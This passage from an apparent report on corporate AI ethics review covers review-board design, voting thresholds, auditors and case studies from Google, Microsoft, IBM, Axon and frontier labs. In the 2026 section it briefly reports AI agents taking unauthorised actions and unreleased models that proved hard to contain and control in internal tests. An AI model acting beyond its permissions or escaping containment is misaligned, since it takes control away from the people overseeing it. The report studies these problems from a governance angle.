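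Reviewing also takes time that somebody has to pay for. Five of the eight boards in Hadley's study relied on volunteers, and one participant said it was hard to get timely work from people whose main jobs came first. The other three made reviewing part of certain jobs. Outside members usually get a fee. Axon, which makes police equipment, paid its former board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums. Good fees attract capable members, but a member who relies on the money may hesitate to annoy the company that pays it. Guaranteeing the fee for a fixed term, whatever the member decides, reduces that pressure.

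The same goes for the body's budget. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, several years in advance, so Meta can't easily punish the board for one unwelcome ruling. The board spends $20 million a year. An internal body needs far less, but it needs enough to commission its own tests, such as the trial on randomly chosen claims, or it will have to rely on the supplier's results.

Reviewers depend most of all on the information they are given. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold facts, delay them or bury them in long documents, sometimes without meaning to. They advise boards to combine several sources and cross-check them. Reviewers should be able to read contracts and sales forecasts, and to talk to engineers without the project manager present. A sales forecast for the tool that predicts rent arrears might have revealed the landlords' involvement months before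 the contract did.

### IBM's layers

IBM set up its AI Ethics Board in 2019 and now calls it the Responsible Technology Board. Each business unit has "focal points", employees trained in AI ethics who see proposals first, handle what they can and forward harder cases. According to IBM (2024), the assessment looks at the data behind a technology, who will use it and where, and whether someone could put it to a harmful secondary use. A committee of the company's most senior leaders oversees the board and, according to IBM, helps decide how much risk the company will accept.

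This arrangement has several advantages. The focal points know the products, and the board can keep decisions consistent across units and reports to the top of the company. IBM (2023) said that the results of the board's reviews were open to all employees, which lets teams learn from precedents and makes it harder to overrule the board quietly.

In 2024 the board included the general manager in charge of product management for IBM's data and AI software. Someone in that job understands the products and can get them changed, but has a conflict of interest when one of them comes up for review and should step aside.

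The board's power is also unclear. IBM's 2024 account gives it a role in "decision-making", but IBM's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* uses the weaker word "advises". The published process ends with "guardrails" for each use, which sounds like conditional approval. IBM gives no refusal rate and doesn't explain what happens when a business unit rejects the board's view. On the company's current page, the co-chairs compare governance to a car's brakes, which "aren't there to stop us" but let IBM drive faster. Brakes allow faster driving only because they can stop the car, so the comparison holds only if governance can stop a project. A firm that copies IBM's layers should add a written veto and a rule for overriding it.

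### How many objections should be enough

Suppose a panel of five reviewers judges each proposal independently. Each reviewer spots a bad project with probability 0.4 and wrongly objects to a good one with probability 0.05. If one objection is enough for a no-go, a bad project gets through only when all five reviewers miss the problem. The chance of that is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the panel catches 92% of bad projects. If at least three reviewers must object, it catches only 32%.

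| Objections needed for a no-go | Bad projects refused | Good projects refused |
|---|---|---|
| One | 92% | 23% |
| Two | 66% | 2% |
| Three (a majority) | 32% | 0.1% |
| Five | 1% | Almost none |

The five reviewers catch fewer bad projects by majority vote than one of them would alone. A majority vote makes the typical reviewer's more likely result even more likely, and these reviewers miss bad projects more often than they catch them. If each had a 60% chance of spotting a bad project, a majority would catch 68%.

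The term "unanimous" can mislead, because a unanimity rule is strict only when it applies to approval, where one objector can block the project. If the firm instead requires a unanimous vote to refuse, almost everything passes, as the table's last row shows.

Under the one-objection rule, most refusals in the earlier example would be mistakes. Of the 224 proposals that triggered a review, 28 raised a serious question. The rule would stop about 26 of those, but also 44 of the 196 harmless ones. Requiring two objections would stop 19 bad projects and 4 good ones. The one-objection rule therefore catches 7 more bad projects but blocks about 40 more good ones. That is worth it only if letting a bad project through does more than about five and a half times as much damage as refusing a good one. It probably is for software that could put innocent people in prison, but not for a tool that suggests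 meeting times.

A firm could set a lower threshold for pausing a project than for refusing it. A single objection could pause the project and send it to a full hearing, where two objections would be enough to refuse it. About 70 of the 224 cases would get that hearing. The extra time should help reviewers notice more than they did on the first reading.

The rule may also change how reviewers behave. A reviewer who can kill a project alone may hesitate to object, or assume that a colleague will do it. If each reviewer's chance of objecting to a bad project fell by half, from 0.4 to 0.2, the one-objection rule would still catch 67% of bad projects, about twice the share that a majority rule catches when the chance is 0.4.

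### When reviewers think alike

The calculation assumed that each reviewer gets a separate chance to notice the problem, which is often false in a meeting. If the other four reviewers follow the first to speak, the panel decides as one reviewer would, rejecting 40% of bad projects and 5% of good ones under any voting rule.

Reviewers can also share a blind spot without influencing one another. Suppose the team's file omits the crucial fact in 30% of bad projects, so none of the five reviewers can spot the problem in those, but each does well enough on the remaining 70% to still catch 40% overall. Under the one-objection rule, the group would then catch 69% of bad projects instead of 92%. A sixth reviewer reading the same file would barely help, but letting one of the five call the customer might help more.

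Members keep some independence if they write down their views before they meet. Northeastern University suggests keeping individual votes anonymous and having one member report every decision. Including members from different professions also helps, but less so if they all work for the same vice-president.

### Quorum, deadlines and silence

A quorum is the number of members who must take part for a decision to count. In the example, under the one-objection rule, three reviewers catch 78% of the bad projects and five catch 92%, so absences favour approval. A team could schedule its hearing for the week when its toughest critic is away. Letting absent members object in writing prevents this, and for serious cases the firm could require particular members to take part.

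The firm must also say whether it counts votes against the whole membership or only those present. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a ten-member board with seven members present, where a majority of the membership is six votes but a majority of those present is four. They warn that a board with a very high quorum or voting threshold may be unable to decide anything. A deadlocked board holds up a project that needs its approval, but lets through one that may proceed unless the board objects.

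A proposal that a trigger has sent to review shouldn't count as approved just because the reviewers missed their deadline. Automatic approval rewards teams for submitting long proposals at inconvenient times, and it means an overworked review body approves more proposals without examining them properly. Automatic rejection would let reviewers stop a project without giving a reason, simply by not reviewing it. When a deadline passes, the case should go to the executive who can override the review body, and that executive must make and sign the decision.

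Deadlines have to be realistic. One of Hadley's finance participants said that low-risk approvals could be nearly instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, full approval of a tool that worked with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks. If a board met monthly to consider the example's 224 cases, it would face about 19 at each meeting, which would take over six hours at 20 minutes each. Some larger boards in Hadley's study gave reviews to groups of three or four members. Northeastern University describes a fast track in which one member can clear a simple case or refer it to the full committee, as research ethics committees already do.

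### Stanford makes the money wait

Stanford University's AI institute doesn't release a grant until the Ethics and Society Review, a panel of academics, has finished reviewing how the research might harm society. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the process in *ESR*. Applicants submit a short statement of the risks and what they will do about them. The institute picks the proposals it would like to fund and sends them to the panel. At least two panellists read each proposal, score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, which the researchers receive without the panellists' names. The full panel discusses the most worrying cases and decides which researchers must respond before it recommends funding.

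In its first year the panel considered 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. It eventually supported all 41, after sending back the six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once.

The panel could delay a grant and recommend against it, but the institute made the final decision. The panel saw itself as a coach and treated a negative recommendation as a last resort. Bernstein and colleagues considered it a problem that panellists tended to act like reviewers, but a firm that wants a legitimacy review should want them to act that way.

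The lead researchers of 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey, and 58% said the coaching process had influenced their project's design. All respondents were willing to go through it again. But a few had applied partly because the programme included an ethics review, and those who didn't answer may have been less enthusiastic.

By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and over $67 million in research funds, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that awards the grants. If the panel thinks no feasible safeguard is enough for the risk, it explains this to the researchers and informs the funder. Its recommendation carries weight but is only advisory. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* lists it as one of seven selection criteria, along with others such as novelty and the team's credentials.

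Companies can review projects at the same stage and give the reviewers a veto. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a firm could tie its review to other resources, such as permission to hire. Computing time would work too, because few AI projects get far without it.

### Approval with conditions

Conditional approval is tempting because it can satisfy everyone involved. One Stanford project proposed sensing workers' stress without touching them. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance, but said only that they would take privacy and users' control seriously. The review panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and another written answer, it recommended the grant, partly because the researchers promised to explain in every paper why their privacy protections were important.

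Anyone can check that promise by reading the papers. But the condition binds only the researchers, and an employer who wants to know which staff are close to breaking point can build the device and ignore what the papers say about privacy. The panel was judging early research, and this may be the most anyone can ask at that stage. A company selling the finished device could do more, such as designing it so that only the wearer can see the readings.

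Every condition of approval needs an owner outside the project team, a date, and a statement of what evidence will show it was met. Suppose the insurer's reviewers approve the software that transcribes calls and flags contradictions, on condition that staff listen to the recording before they question a claimant. The claims department shouldn't certify its own compliance. Internal auditors could sample 50 flagged calls a month and check in the system's logs whether anyone played the recordings.

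The approval should also specify what happens if the team misses a condition. If the condition applies before release, the firm doesn't release the product. If it applies after release, the firm switches the feature off by a stated date unless the team has fixed the problem. Only the executive who could override a no-go should be able to extend that date, because a condition that the project manager can waive isn't binding.

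Checks also have to come early enough to affect the project. Stanford's panel planned to revisit researchers' commitments in their annual grant reports, but a seed grant lasts one year, so the money has gone by the time the report arrives. Continued monitoring is also a challenge for companies, according to seven of Hadley's 17 participants.

Some conditions amount to refusals. If the reviewers approved the voice software "provided that scores do not depend on the claimant's voice", they would be asking for a different product. They should refuse this one and invite a new proposal, because a team that receives approval will start work and argue about the condition's wording later.

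### Outside boards and auditors

An internal body can get information more easily than an external one, which can speak more freely. Schuett and colleagues add that an outside organisation could work for several companies and build up expertise. They expect few companies to agree to an outside board with real power, because it would reduce the company's own power. Outside boards can also collapse, as Google's and Axon's did.

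Six US technology companies each have until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team that monitors the safety of their models and to hire an external auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a safety accord with the White House in September. Officials from the Trump administration's AI task force met them on 3 December (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

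The accord doesn't appear to let an auditor stop anything. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as "nonbinding", and Faisal reports no penalty for missing the dates. An auditor who thought a model unsafe could tell the company, which would decide what to do. The auditor also monitors safety, which is a different question from legitimacy.

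A company could give its auditor more power by contract. It might promise not to release a model without a clean report, and to publish any decision to break that promise. Customers or insurers could have a similar effect by refusing to deal with a company that lacks such a report. The company would still choose and pay the auditor, and would probably negotiate what the audit covers.

Among Hadley's participants, only those in finance were actively using outside audits. Others saw practical obstacles. Four said that nobody had defined what makes an audit effective, and two mentioned the cost. One said that audit papers are useless if the company's lawyers keep them confidential under legal privilege.

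An auditor may be more useful for checking the review body than for replacing it. Without judging any product, an auditor could take 30 decisions from the past year and find out whether a quorum took part, whether the reviewers saw the documents they asked for, who checked the conditions, and whether an executive signed each override. The auditor should report to the directors, since the executives who sign overrides would have a reason to withhold the findings.

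## Projects that review stopped, changed or let through

Companies rarely publish their go or no-go decisions on AI systems. Outsiders usually learn of a refusal when an executive describes it to a journalist, or when reviewers resign and explain why.

### Four decisions that companies described to Reuters

In 2021 Reuters interviewed the heads of AI ethics at Google, Microsoft and IBM about technologies that their internal committees had held back. The investigation, which Claims Journal republished, covers four main decisions.

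The first began in September 2020, when a financial firm wanted Google's cloud business to build software that would help decide whom to lend to. Google expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. The proposal went to a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known inside the company as Lemonaid. In October they voted unanimously against it. They concluded that the software would have to learn from past data and so might repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

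Lemonaid had rejected three similar proposals in the previous year, including one from a credit card company. This time it told staff to skip all deals involving creditworthiness until the concerns could be resolved. Tracy Pizzo Frey, who sat on the committee, and her counterpart in sales had both been eager for a broader ruling. Such a ruling helps salespeople avoid spending months courting a client whom the committee will turn away.

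The committee also told the sales team that Google Cloud aimed to develop credit products someday, once research on bias had caught up. The decision was therefore a deferral, though the policy, as Reuters described it, did not specify how much research would be enough. The committee also did not address the main question of legitimacy. It objected that the predictions might be unfair, which implies that it would have accepted fair ones.

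In 2020, Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, a company-wide panel of more than a dozen senior executives and engineers, decided to hold back new services that read emotions from faces. One reason was that people in different cultures associate facial cues with different feelings. A second cloud committee, called Iced Tea, blocked 13 emotions, including embarrassment and contentment, that Google had planned to add to a photo-sorting tool.

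The same tool had been sorting faces into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015. Iced Tea placed that service under review, and Google said it might replace it with one that describes facial movements, such as frowning, without interpreting them. But Google was still offering the old labels when it spoke to Reuters. If a face is poor evidence of contentment in some cultures, it is probably poor evidence of joy too. The difference is that customers were already using the joy label, and firms find it harder to remove an existing feature than to decide against adding a new one.

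Microsoft developed Custom Neural Voice, software that could copy a person's voice from a short sample. It might restore speech to people who had lost it, or be used to fake a politician's statements. The company's Sensitive Uses panel debated the product for more than two years and consulted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. In February 2021 the panel approved a full release on condition that Microsoft verify the speaker's consent and that specially trained staff approve purchases. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI*, customers must also apply for access and state what they want the voice for. By 2023, customers included AT&T and the insurer Progressive.

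Reuters described all of these decisions as vetoes, but the voice software got conditional approval. The conditions were good because a consent check comes before anyone has a copied voice to misuse. But they depend on Microsoft continuing to enforce them against paying customers.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's ethics board refused. Christina Montgomery, who co-chaired the board, told Reuters that manual checks would suffice and intrude less on privacy, because nobody would keep the photos for an AI database. Of the four decisions, this one comes closest to a legitimacy review, because the board had found a simpler method that made the cameras unnecessary, however accurate they were. Six months later IBM announced that it was discontinuing its face-recognition service, so the board never had to apply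 its position to a string of similar requests.

All four accounts rely on the companies' own statements. Reuters got its details from the people who ran the reviews, and it named none of the clients whom Google and IBM turned down. The details are specific enough to be credible, with dates, committee sizes and reasons, but they don't show how many doubtful proposals the same committees approved. A refusal made in 2020 also doesn't show what the company does now, particularly when it was a deferral that could lapse without an announcement. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe told Reuters that transparent and independent ethics committees might be better than any other solution, but didn't think companies would create them.

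### Microsoft and the police

In April 2019 Brad Smith told a conference at Stanford University that Microsoft had turned down a California law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Officers would have used it to scan everyone they pulled over and look for a match among suspects. According to Claims Journal (2019), Microsoft refused because the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white people and men, so officers would have wrongly held women and minorities more often than others.

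Microsoft has since explained the decision differently. *Governing AI*, published in 2023, describes the police plan as premature. It mentions the difficulty of recognising faces in an uncontrolled setting, but also the need for public discussion and new laws. A Microsoft training page appears to describe the same case without naming the agency. In that version, a group of specialists decided not to support the traffic stops, staff explained the problems to the customer, and the customer chose not to pursue the idea.

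These versions have different consequences. Microsoft can reduce bias by retraining its software, which would answer the objection Smith gave in 2019, but it can't pass a law. The ending matters too, because if the customer gave up after a conversation, the case doesn't show whether the reviewers could have refused one who insisted.

According to the training page, the agency also wanted to use face recognition to check people into prison and to verify prisoners' identities as they moved around. Microsoft agreed to a trial with human control over the system and training for prison staff. Speaking in 2019 about a prison he didn't name, Smith said the setting was limited and the technology would make the prison safer. Matching is more accurate in a limited setting, but prisoners have less power to avoid a camera than almost anyone, and neither account explains how Microsoft weighed that.

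Smith also described a customer who wanted face recognition on cameras covering the capital of a country that Freedom House, an American group that rates political liberty, classed as not free. Microsoft declined because the cameras would have suppressed freedom of assembly. A perfectly accurate system would have suppressed it more effectively, so the decision was about legitimacy rather than accuracy. Outsiders can't check the account because Microsoft wouldn't name the country or the customer.

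The company's position on police has hardened since then. In June 2020 Smith said that Microsoft would not sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). This was a deferral with a clear condition for reopening, which Google's policy on lending did not offer. In 2022 Microsoft began requiring new customers to apply before they could use its face recognition, and gave existing customers a year to do the same.

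A later code of conduct bans police anywhere in the world from using Microsoft's cloud service for real-time face recognition on mobile cameras, including dashcams. TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want police forces using Azure AI for facial recognition* points out that the wording may still let police outside the United States use fixed cameras, or search recordings at the station. Still, a decision about one customer became a rule for all of them, and the rule goes beyond the 2019 argument about training data.

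### Google's council

In late March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside advisers on its use of AI. One of them, Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University, withdrew within days, saying it was not the right forum for this work. More than 2,400 Google employees then signed a petition to remove another adviser, Kay Coles James, head of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over comments they called anti-trans and anti-immigrant. A little more than a week after announcing the council, Google dissolved it and said it couldn't function as planned "in the current environment".

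The council collapsed before it had time to judge a product, so it is poor evidence about what outside advisers can achieve. The dispute was about who should sit on it. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve, thought that political diversity made sense and didn't believe the council was just for show. But Liz O'Sullivan, a technology worker, told the Press Herald that she distrusted any board with no authority to restrain the company. A firm can avoid part of this trouble by deciding what powers the board will have and how its members will be chosen before announcing any names.

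Google's employees had already stopped a project without a council. The company was supplying AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon under Project Maven, and it dropped the contract after employees objected on ethical grounds. O'Sullivan had left another company, Clarifai, over its work on the same programme. A supplier may be able to decide only whether to take part, and its refusal does not mean that the system will not exist.

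### Axon's two reversals

Axon, the police-equipment maker, had an AI ethics board that could advise the company but not overrule it. In 2019 the board considered whether Axon's body cameras should recognise faces. In its first report, the board found the technology too unreliable, and Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, accepted the advice. Malwarebytes' *Canadian police trialing facial recognition bodycams* (2025) quotes Smith as citing serious ethical concerns and technological limitations.

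In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a live test of Axon cameras that look for about 7,000 people on a "high risk" watch list. Officers wearing the cameras don't get alerts about matches during the trial, and the police and Axon say they delete images that match nobody. A former chair of the ethics board told the Associated Press about concerns with the project, Sentinel Colorado reported.

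Better software could resolve the objection about reliability, but not an objection to police identifying passers-by at all. By 2025, most of the board members who might have raised the second objection inside Axon had left because of a different product.

That product was Project ION, a Taser mounted on a drone or robot. In 2022 Axon proposed a small pilot in which police would use the weapon only where it might spare them from firing a gun. The board took seriously the chance that this would save lives, and drew up safeguards in case the pilot went ahead. It said that Axon should never release a drone that could fire autonomously, that officers should try to calm a situation first, and that a police agency should get permission from its legislature before using the weapon.

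In May the board voted 8–4 against the pilot anyway. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, by the members who later resigned, gives the reasons for the vote. Officers had misused Tasers on children, elderly people and people already restrained. A literature review that the board commissioned found mixed evidence on how Tasers affect the use of force. Most importantly, the majority thought that some police agencies fail to enforce their own policies or hold bad officers to account.

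This last argument is unusual among published refusals because the majority rejected the pilot even with the meaningful safeguards Axon had offered. All of those safeguards would have relied on police agencies to follow them. Removing the weapon was the only change to the drone that could have resolved the objection.

Weeks later, on 2 June, Axon responded to the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, by announcing that it would develop Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras that stream live video. The board had never evaluated this use. Barry Friedman, its former chair, told The Markup (2023) that he had begged Smith not to announce the plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Smith argued that the drone could save lives and that the public needed to discuss the idea, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts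 plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

Smith's first point deserves weight because four board members had been willing to try a narrower version. His second point doesn't explain why Axon bypassed its own reviewers, since the company could have consulted them first and held the public discussion a few weeks later.

On 6 June nine of the 12 members resigned, and Axon halted the project. In Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always understood their role to be advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before. But Axon had also withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media after they urged it to.

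Axon went ahead with its armed drone after reviewers voted 8–4 against it, and stopped, at least for a while, only after a public mass resignation. Reviewers can resign only once, and those who left lost the access to Axon's product plans that they had valued highly. The former members later wrote that Axon was still promoting armed drones at its own conference. By September 2023 the company had also bought a maker of military drones.

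### A customer's use that came to light later

Axon's reviewers knew about the plan before the public did, but reviewers at a cloud company may know less than a newspaper about how customers use its services. In May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that Israel's military had used the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. Three months later, the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank.

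Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate the new report. In September Brad Smith announced that the company had found evidence supporting parts of it and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its reason was that it does not supply technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. This is an objection to the purpose of the work, so it would have justified refusing the work at the start.

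Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information Microsoft couldn't get, because the company does not look at what customers store. A review of ordinary cloud storage would therefore have had little evidence to consider unless the customer had described its plans honestly. A supplier that can't inspect how customers use its service can at least prohibit certain uses in the contract and investigate quickly when an outsider reports a violation.

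### Frontier laboratories in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced several delays in 2026, and some news reports treated two of them as one. One was a delay to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) gives the main reasons as securing the model's weights and improving its alignment. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them has the model. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

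Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which are meant to catch dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" it wanted for more capable models. As a third measure, it had limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on both measures.

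Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell who made these decisions. Amodei writes "we", and neither Johnson nor Lotz identifies a review body that demanded a delay or an executive who resisted one. Evaluators from organisations such as METR might be able to find out, because Anthropic has given them access similar to an employee's.

In 2023 Anthropic pledged in writing never to train a model unless adequate safety measures were already in place. It dropped that commitment in February 2026 and promised only to match its competitors' safety efforts, according to The Next Web. The November delay shows that executives can still choose to wait, but an employee who thinks the safeguards are inadequate now has to persuade someone without that pledge to cite.

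Two earlier decisions in the same year lasted a few months at most. In April Anthropic revealed a model called Mythos but held back all models of that class, partly because it considered Mythos too good at getting past cybersecurity defences. In June it released one of them, Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). Critics soon objected that Anthropic was quietly downgrading certain requests to Fable 5. The April decision thus delayed the release, which came with restrictions that the company had not told users enough about.

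In the summer, Anthropic temporarily stopped some training and some tests of its models' hacking abilities after its AI agents took unauthorised actions, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). OpenAI had also paused some work on models over safety concerns.

Anthropic postponed one training run by six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities and got a median delay of two to three days, about 5–7% of the postponement. The group says in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that this is probably a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic continued its research during the postponement.

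Anthropic is also trying a rule of waiting 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to help build better ones. If it kept this rule for every model while AI research was speeding up, the forecasters expect it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. These results are uncertain and come from one forecasting model, but they suggest that repeating a short wait for every model can achieve more than a single long wait.

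Anthropic also changed more than the six-week figure suggests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, but rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the same weekend, so the rise doesn't prove that investors reward caution.

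The stated reason for each of these delays was safety or security. Nobody at Anthropic announced that a model should not exist, or that a particular use of it would be wrong even if it worked as intended. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the size of the risk depends on how companies build it. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company's position is therefore that AI should exist as long as someone can build it safely, and the company judges for itself whether that is still true.

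In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the debates describe the two companies' strongest unreleased models. Many employees no longer believe that anyone can release these models safely, because the models were hard or impossible to contain and control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several fear that executives will put profits first.

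Employees have also discussed keeping the most powerful models inside the company. That would stop a model's release but not its development, and staff would go on using it. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may hold back even when it is costly. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Mills's sources are anonymous and describe opinions, not votes, so their account shows how widespread the doubts are, but not that anyone who holds them can stop a release.

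### What the stopped projects have in common

Most of the refusals came early and concerned a single customer. Google's lending client, IBM's fever client and the two customers Microsoft turned down over surveillance all wanted something the company had not yet built or installed for them. Refusing meant losing a sale, but it did not take a product away from existing users. By contrast, Google's four emotion labels were already on the market and stayed there while the committee deliberated.

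The objectors who succeeded also had either the power to decide or public attention. Lemonaid's vote decided the matter inside Google. Axon's board had no such power and got its way on the drone only by resigning publicly. Google's employees likewise got their way on drone video by protesting. In none of the published cases did reviewers without formal power quietly stop a project that a chief executive was determined to pursue.

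Some reasons for refusing a project are likely to last longer than others. A firm can remove some objections itself, but removing others depends on someone else.

| Project | What would answer the objection | Can the firm bring it about? |
|---|---|---|
| Axon's face-matching cameras, on reliability | More accurate matching | Yes |
| Anthropic's next pretraining run | Better security and alignment | Yes, by its own standard |
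| Google's lending software | A reliable way to avoid repeating past discrimination | Partly, through research |
| Microsoft's sales to American police | A national law on face recognition | No |
| IBM's fever cameras | Proof that manual checks don't work | No |
| Cameras across an unfree capital | A government that tolerates protest | No |
| Axon's armed drone pilot | Police agencies that enforce their own rules | No |

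Axon has already returned to face matching, and Anthropic to the Mythos-class models that it had held back until it was satisfied with the risks. These reversals are not necessarily mistakes, because both refusals rested at least partly on the state of the technology. The last row, however, is a warning that an executive who disagrees with a refusal may disregard it even when the reason for it is a lasting one. Axon went on promoting armed drones although nothing suggests that the police had changed.

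These patterns come from a small, selected set of cases. Companies choose which refusals to describe, and they have little reason to mention a shameful proposal they nearly accepted. Accounts from reviewers who resigned describe failures. Nobody reports it when a committee quietly approves a harmless product or refuses a terrible one.

Selective disclosure can make the more lenient of two companies look stricter. Suppose one company refuses 4 of 400 proposals and tells a journalist about 3 of them, while another refuses 40 of 400 and says nothing. The first would look stricter, although its refusal rate is a tenth of the other's. Microsoft's strictness is also hard to judge from public information, because its reviewers have handled hundreds of Sensitive Uses cases but only a handful of its refusals are publicly known. There are three different versions of what happened in one of them.

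## Pressures that turn review into a formality

A rubber stamp is a review that would approve a proposal whatever its merits. Firms rarely set out to create one. A review body can have capable members, a good review form and written authority to veto projects, and still approve everything because it sees projects too late or because its members suffer for objecting.

Most of the evidence on these pressures comes from interviews, which can show how a pressure works but are poor evidence of how common it is. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, asked practitioners which parts of their organisations helped or hindered responsible AI work. Later researchers put similar questions to ethics staff, engineers and product managers. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, instead compared public documents on Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft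 and concluded that competition can weaken oversight that formally remains in place.

### The launch date comes first

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. The researchers had contacted more than 150, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Participants said that product teams were usually friendly and often agreed with them, but had no time. Company leaders set launch dates to beat investors' expectations, so product managers resisted recommendations that might cause a delay. Teams often asked for advice only after training the model. One former ethics worker said that no vice-president wanted to defend a team that got in the way of somebody else's launch.

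A fixed launch date limits what reviewers can ask for. With three weeks left, they can request a warning label or a smaller first release, but not a six-month trial unless someone senior cancels the date.

A firm can check whether early promises have made its reviews a formality. For each recent project, it can compare the date someone first promised the project to a customer, an investor or the public with the date reviewers first saw it. If the promise usually came first, the reviewers are mostly negotiating over details.

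Companies can counter this pressure by forbidding outside promises until the review is over. Ali and colleagues' participants had better experiences when teams consulted them at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still change a product's direction. This is some evidence that early review leads to more changes, but the study didn't compare early and late reviews, so it doesn't show whether early review leads to more refusals.

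### Money already spent

Suppose the home insurer's voice software would cost £500,000 to install and save £450,000. Reviewers who see the proposal in January can refuse it on cost alone. By June the insurer has spent £400,000. Finishing would cost another £100,000 and still save £450,000, so on cost alone the same reviewers should now let it continue.

The reviewers in this example have reasoned correctly, although people often blame such decisions on the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because of money already spent. Honest claimants would face the same delays as before, but in June the moral objection has to outweigh a £350,000 gain, whereas in January it came on top of a £50,000 loss.

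Stack Overflow's *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (2022) describes the same problem from experience. Engineers often apply ethics principles while building a system, long after someone senior has decided to build it for a particular client. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers in mid-2022 and interviewed 21 of them. One suspected that the telecoms product he was improving served government surveillance. He felt he had no power over this because the product was already in use and he was making only minor upgrades.

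Money already spent on a project puts pressure on reviewers to approve it, as can be seen when the review papers give past spending as a reason to proceed. A firm can counter this by withholding most of the budget until the review body has decided, a rule the finance department can enforce without making ethical judgments. The best evidence on withholding funds comes from Stanford's grant review, which influenced many designs but refused no proposals in its first year. Withholding money evidently gets a team's attention, but nobody has shown that it leads to refusals.

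### Reviewers who depend on the product

If the head of a product unit sets a reviewer's pay, the reviewer has a reason to approve that unit's products. None of these researchers compared reviewers by who set their pay, but they found weaker forms of the same dependence.

Some of the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed had no budget for relabelling data or testing a model for fairness, so they tried to persuade product teams to pay for this work from project funds. It is awkward to refuse a manager's product after asking that manager for money. Consultants in Widder and colleagues' study had a similar problem with clients, whose opinion of them affected future contracts.

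Targets have a similar effect. Many technology companies use a "North Star" metric, a number such as user engagement that everyone is supposed to raise. One former intern told Ali and colleagues that his team had to show that leaving a product alone would lose the company more money than slowing its use. He never saw strong enough evidence to show this. The company put the burden of proof on the people urging caution, whereas a legitimacy review puts it on the developers.

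Product managers, who coordinate a product's design, engineering and schedule, face the same incentives. In *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, a study funded by Google, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them in the United States and surveyed 303 people in product jobs in several countries. One manager said promotions depended heavily on shipping products, so anyone who stopped a release without offering a way forward was harming colleagues' careers. In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly.

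This dependence is visible in appraisal forms and budgets. The warning signs are that a reviewer's targets include the number of launches supported, or that the product manager can cancel a safety test to save money.

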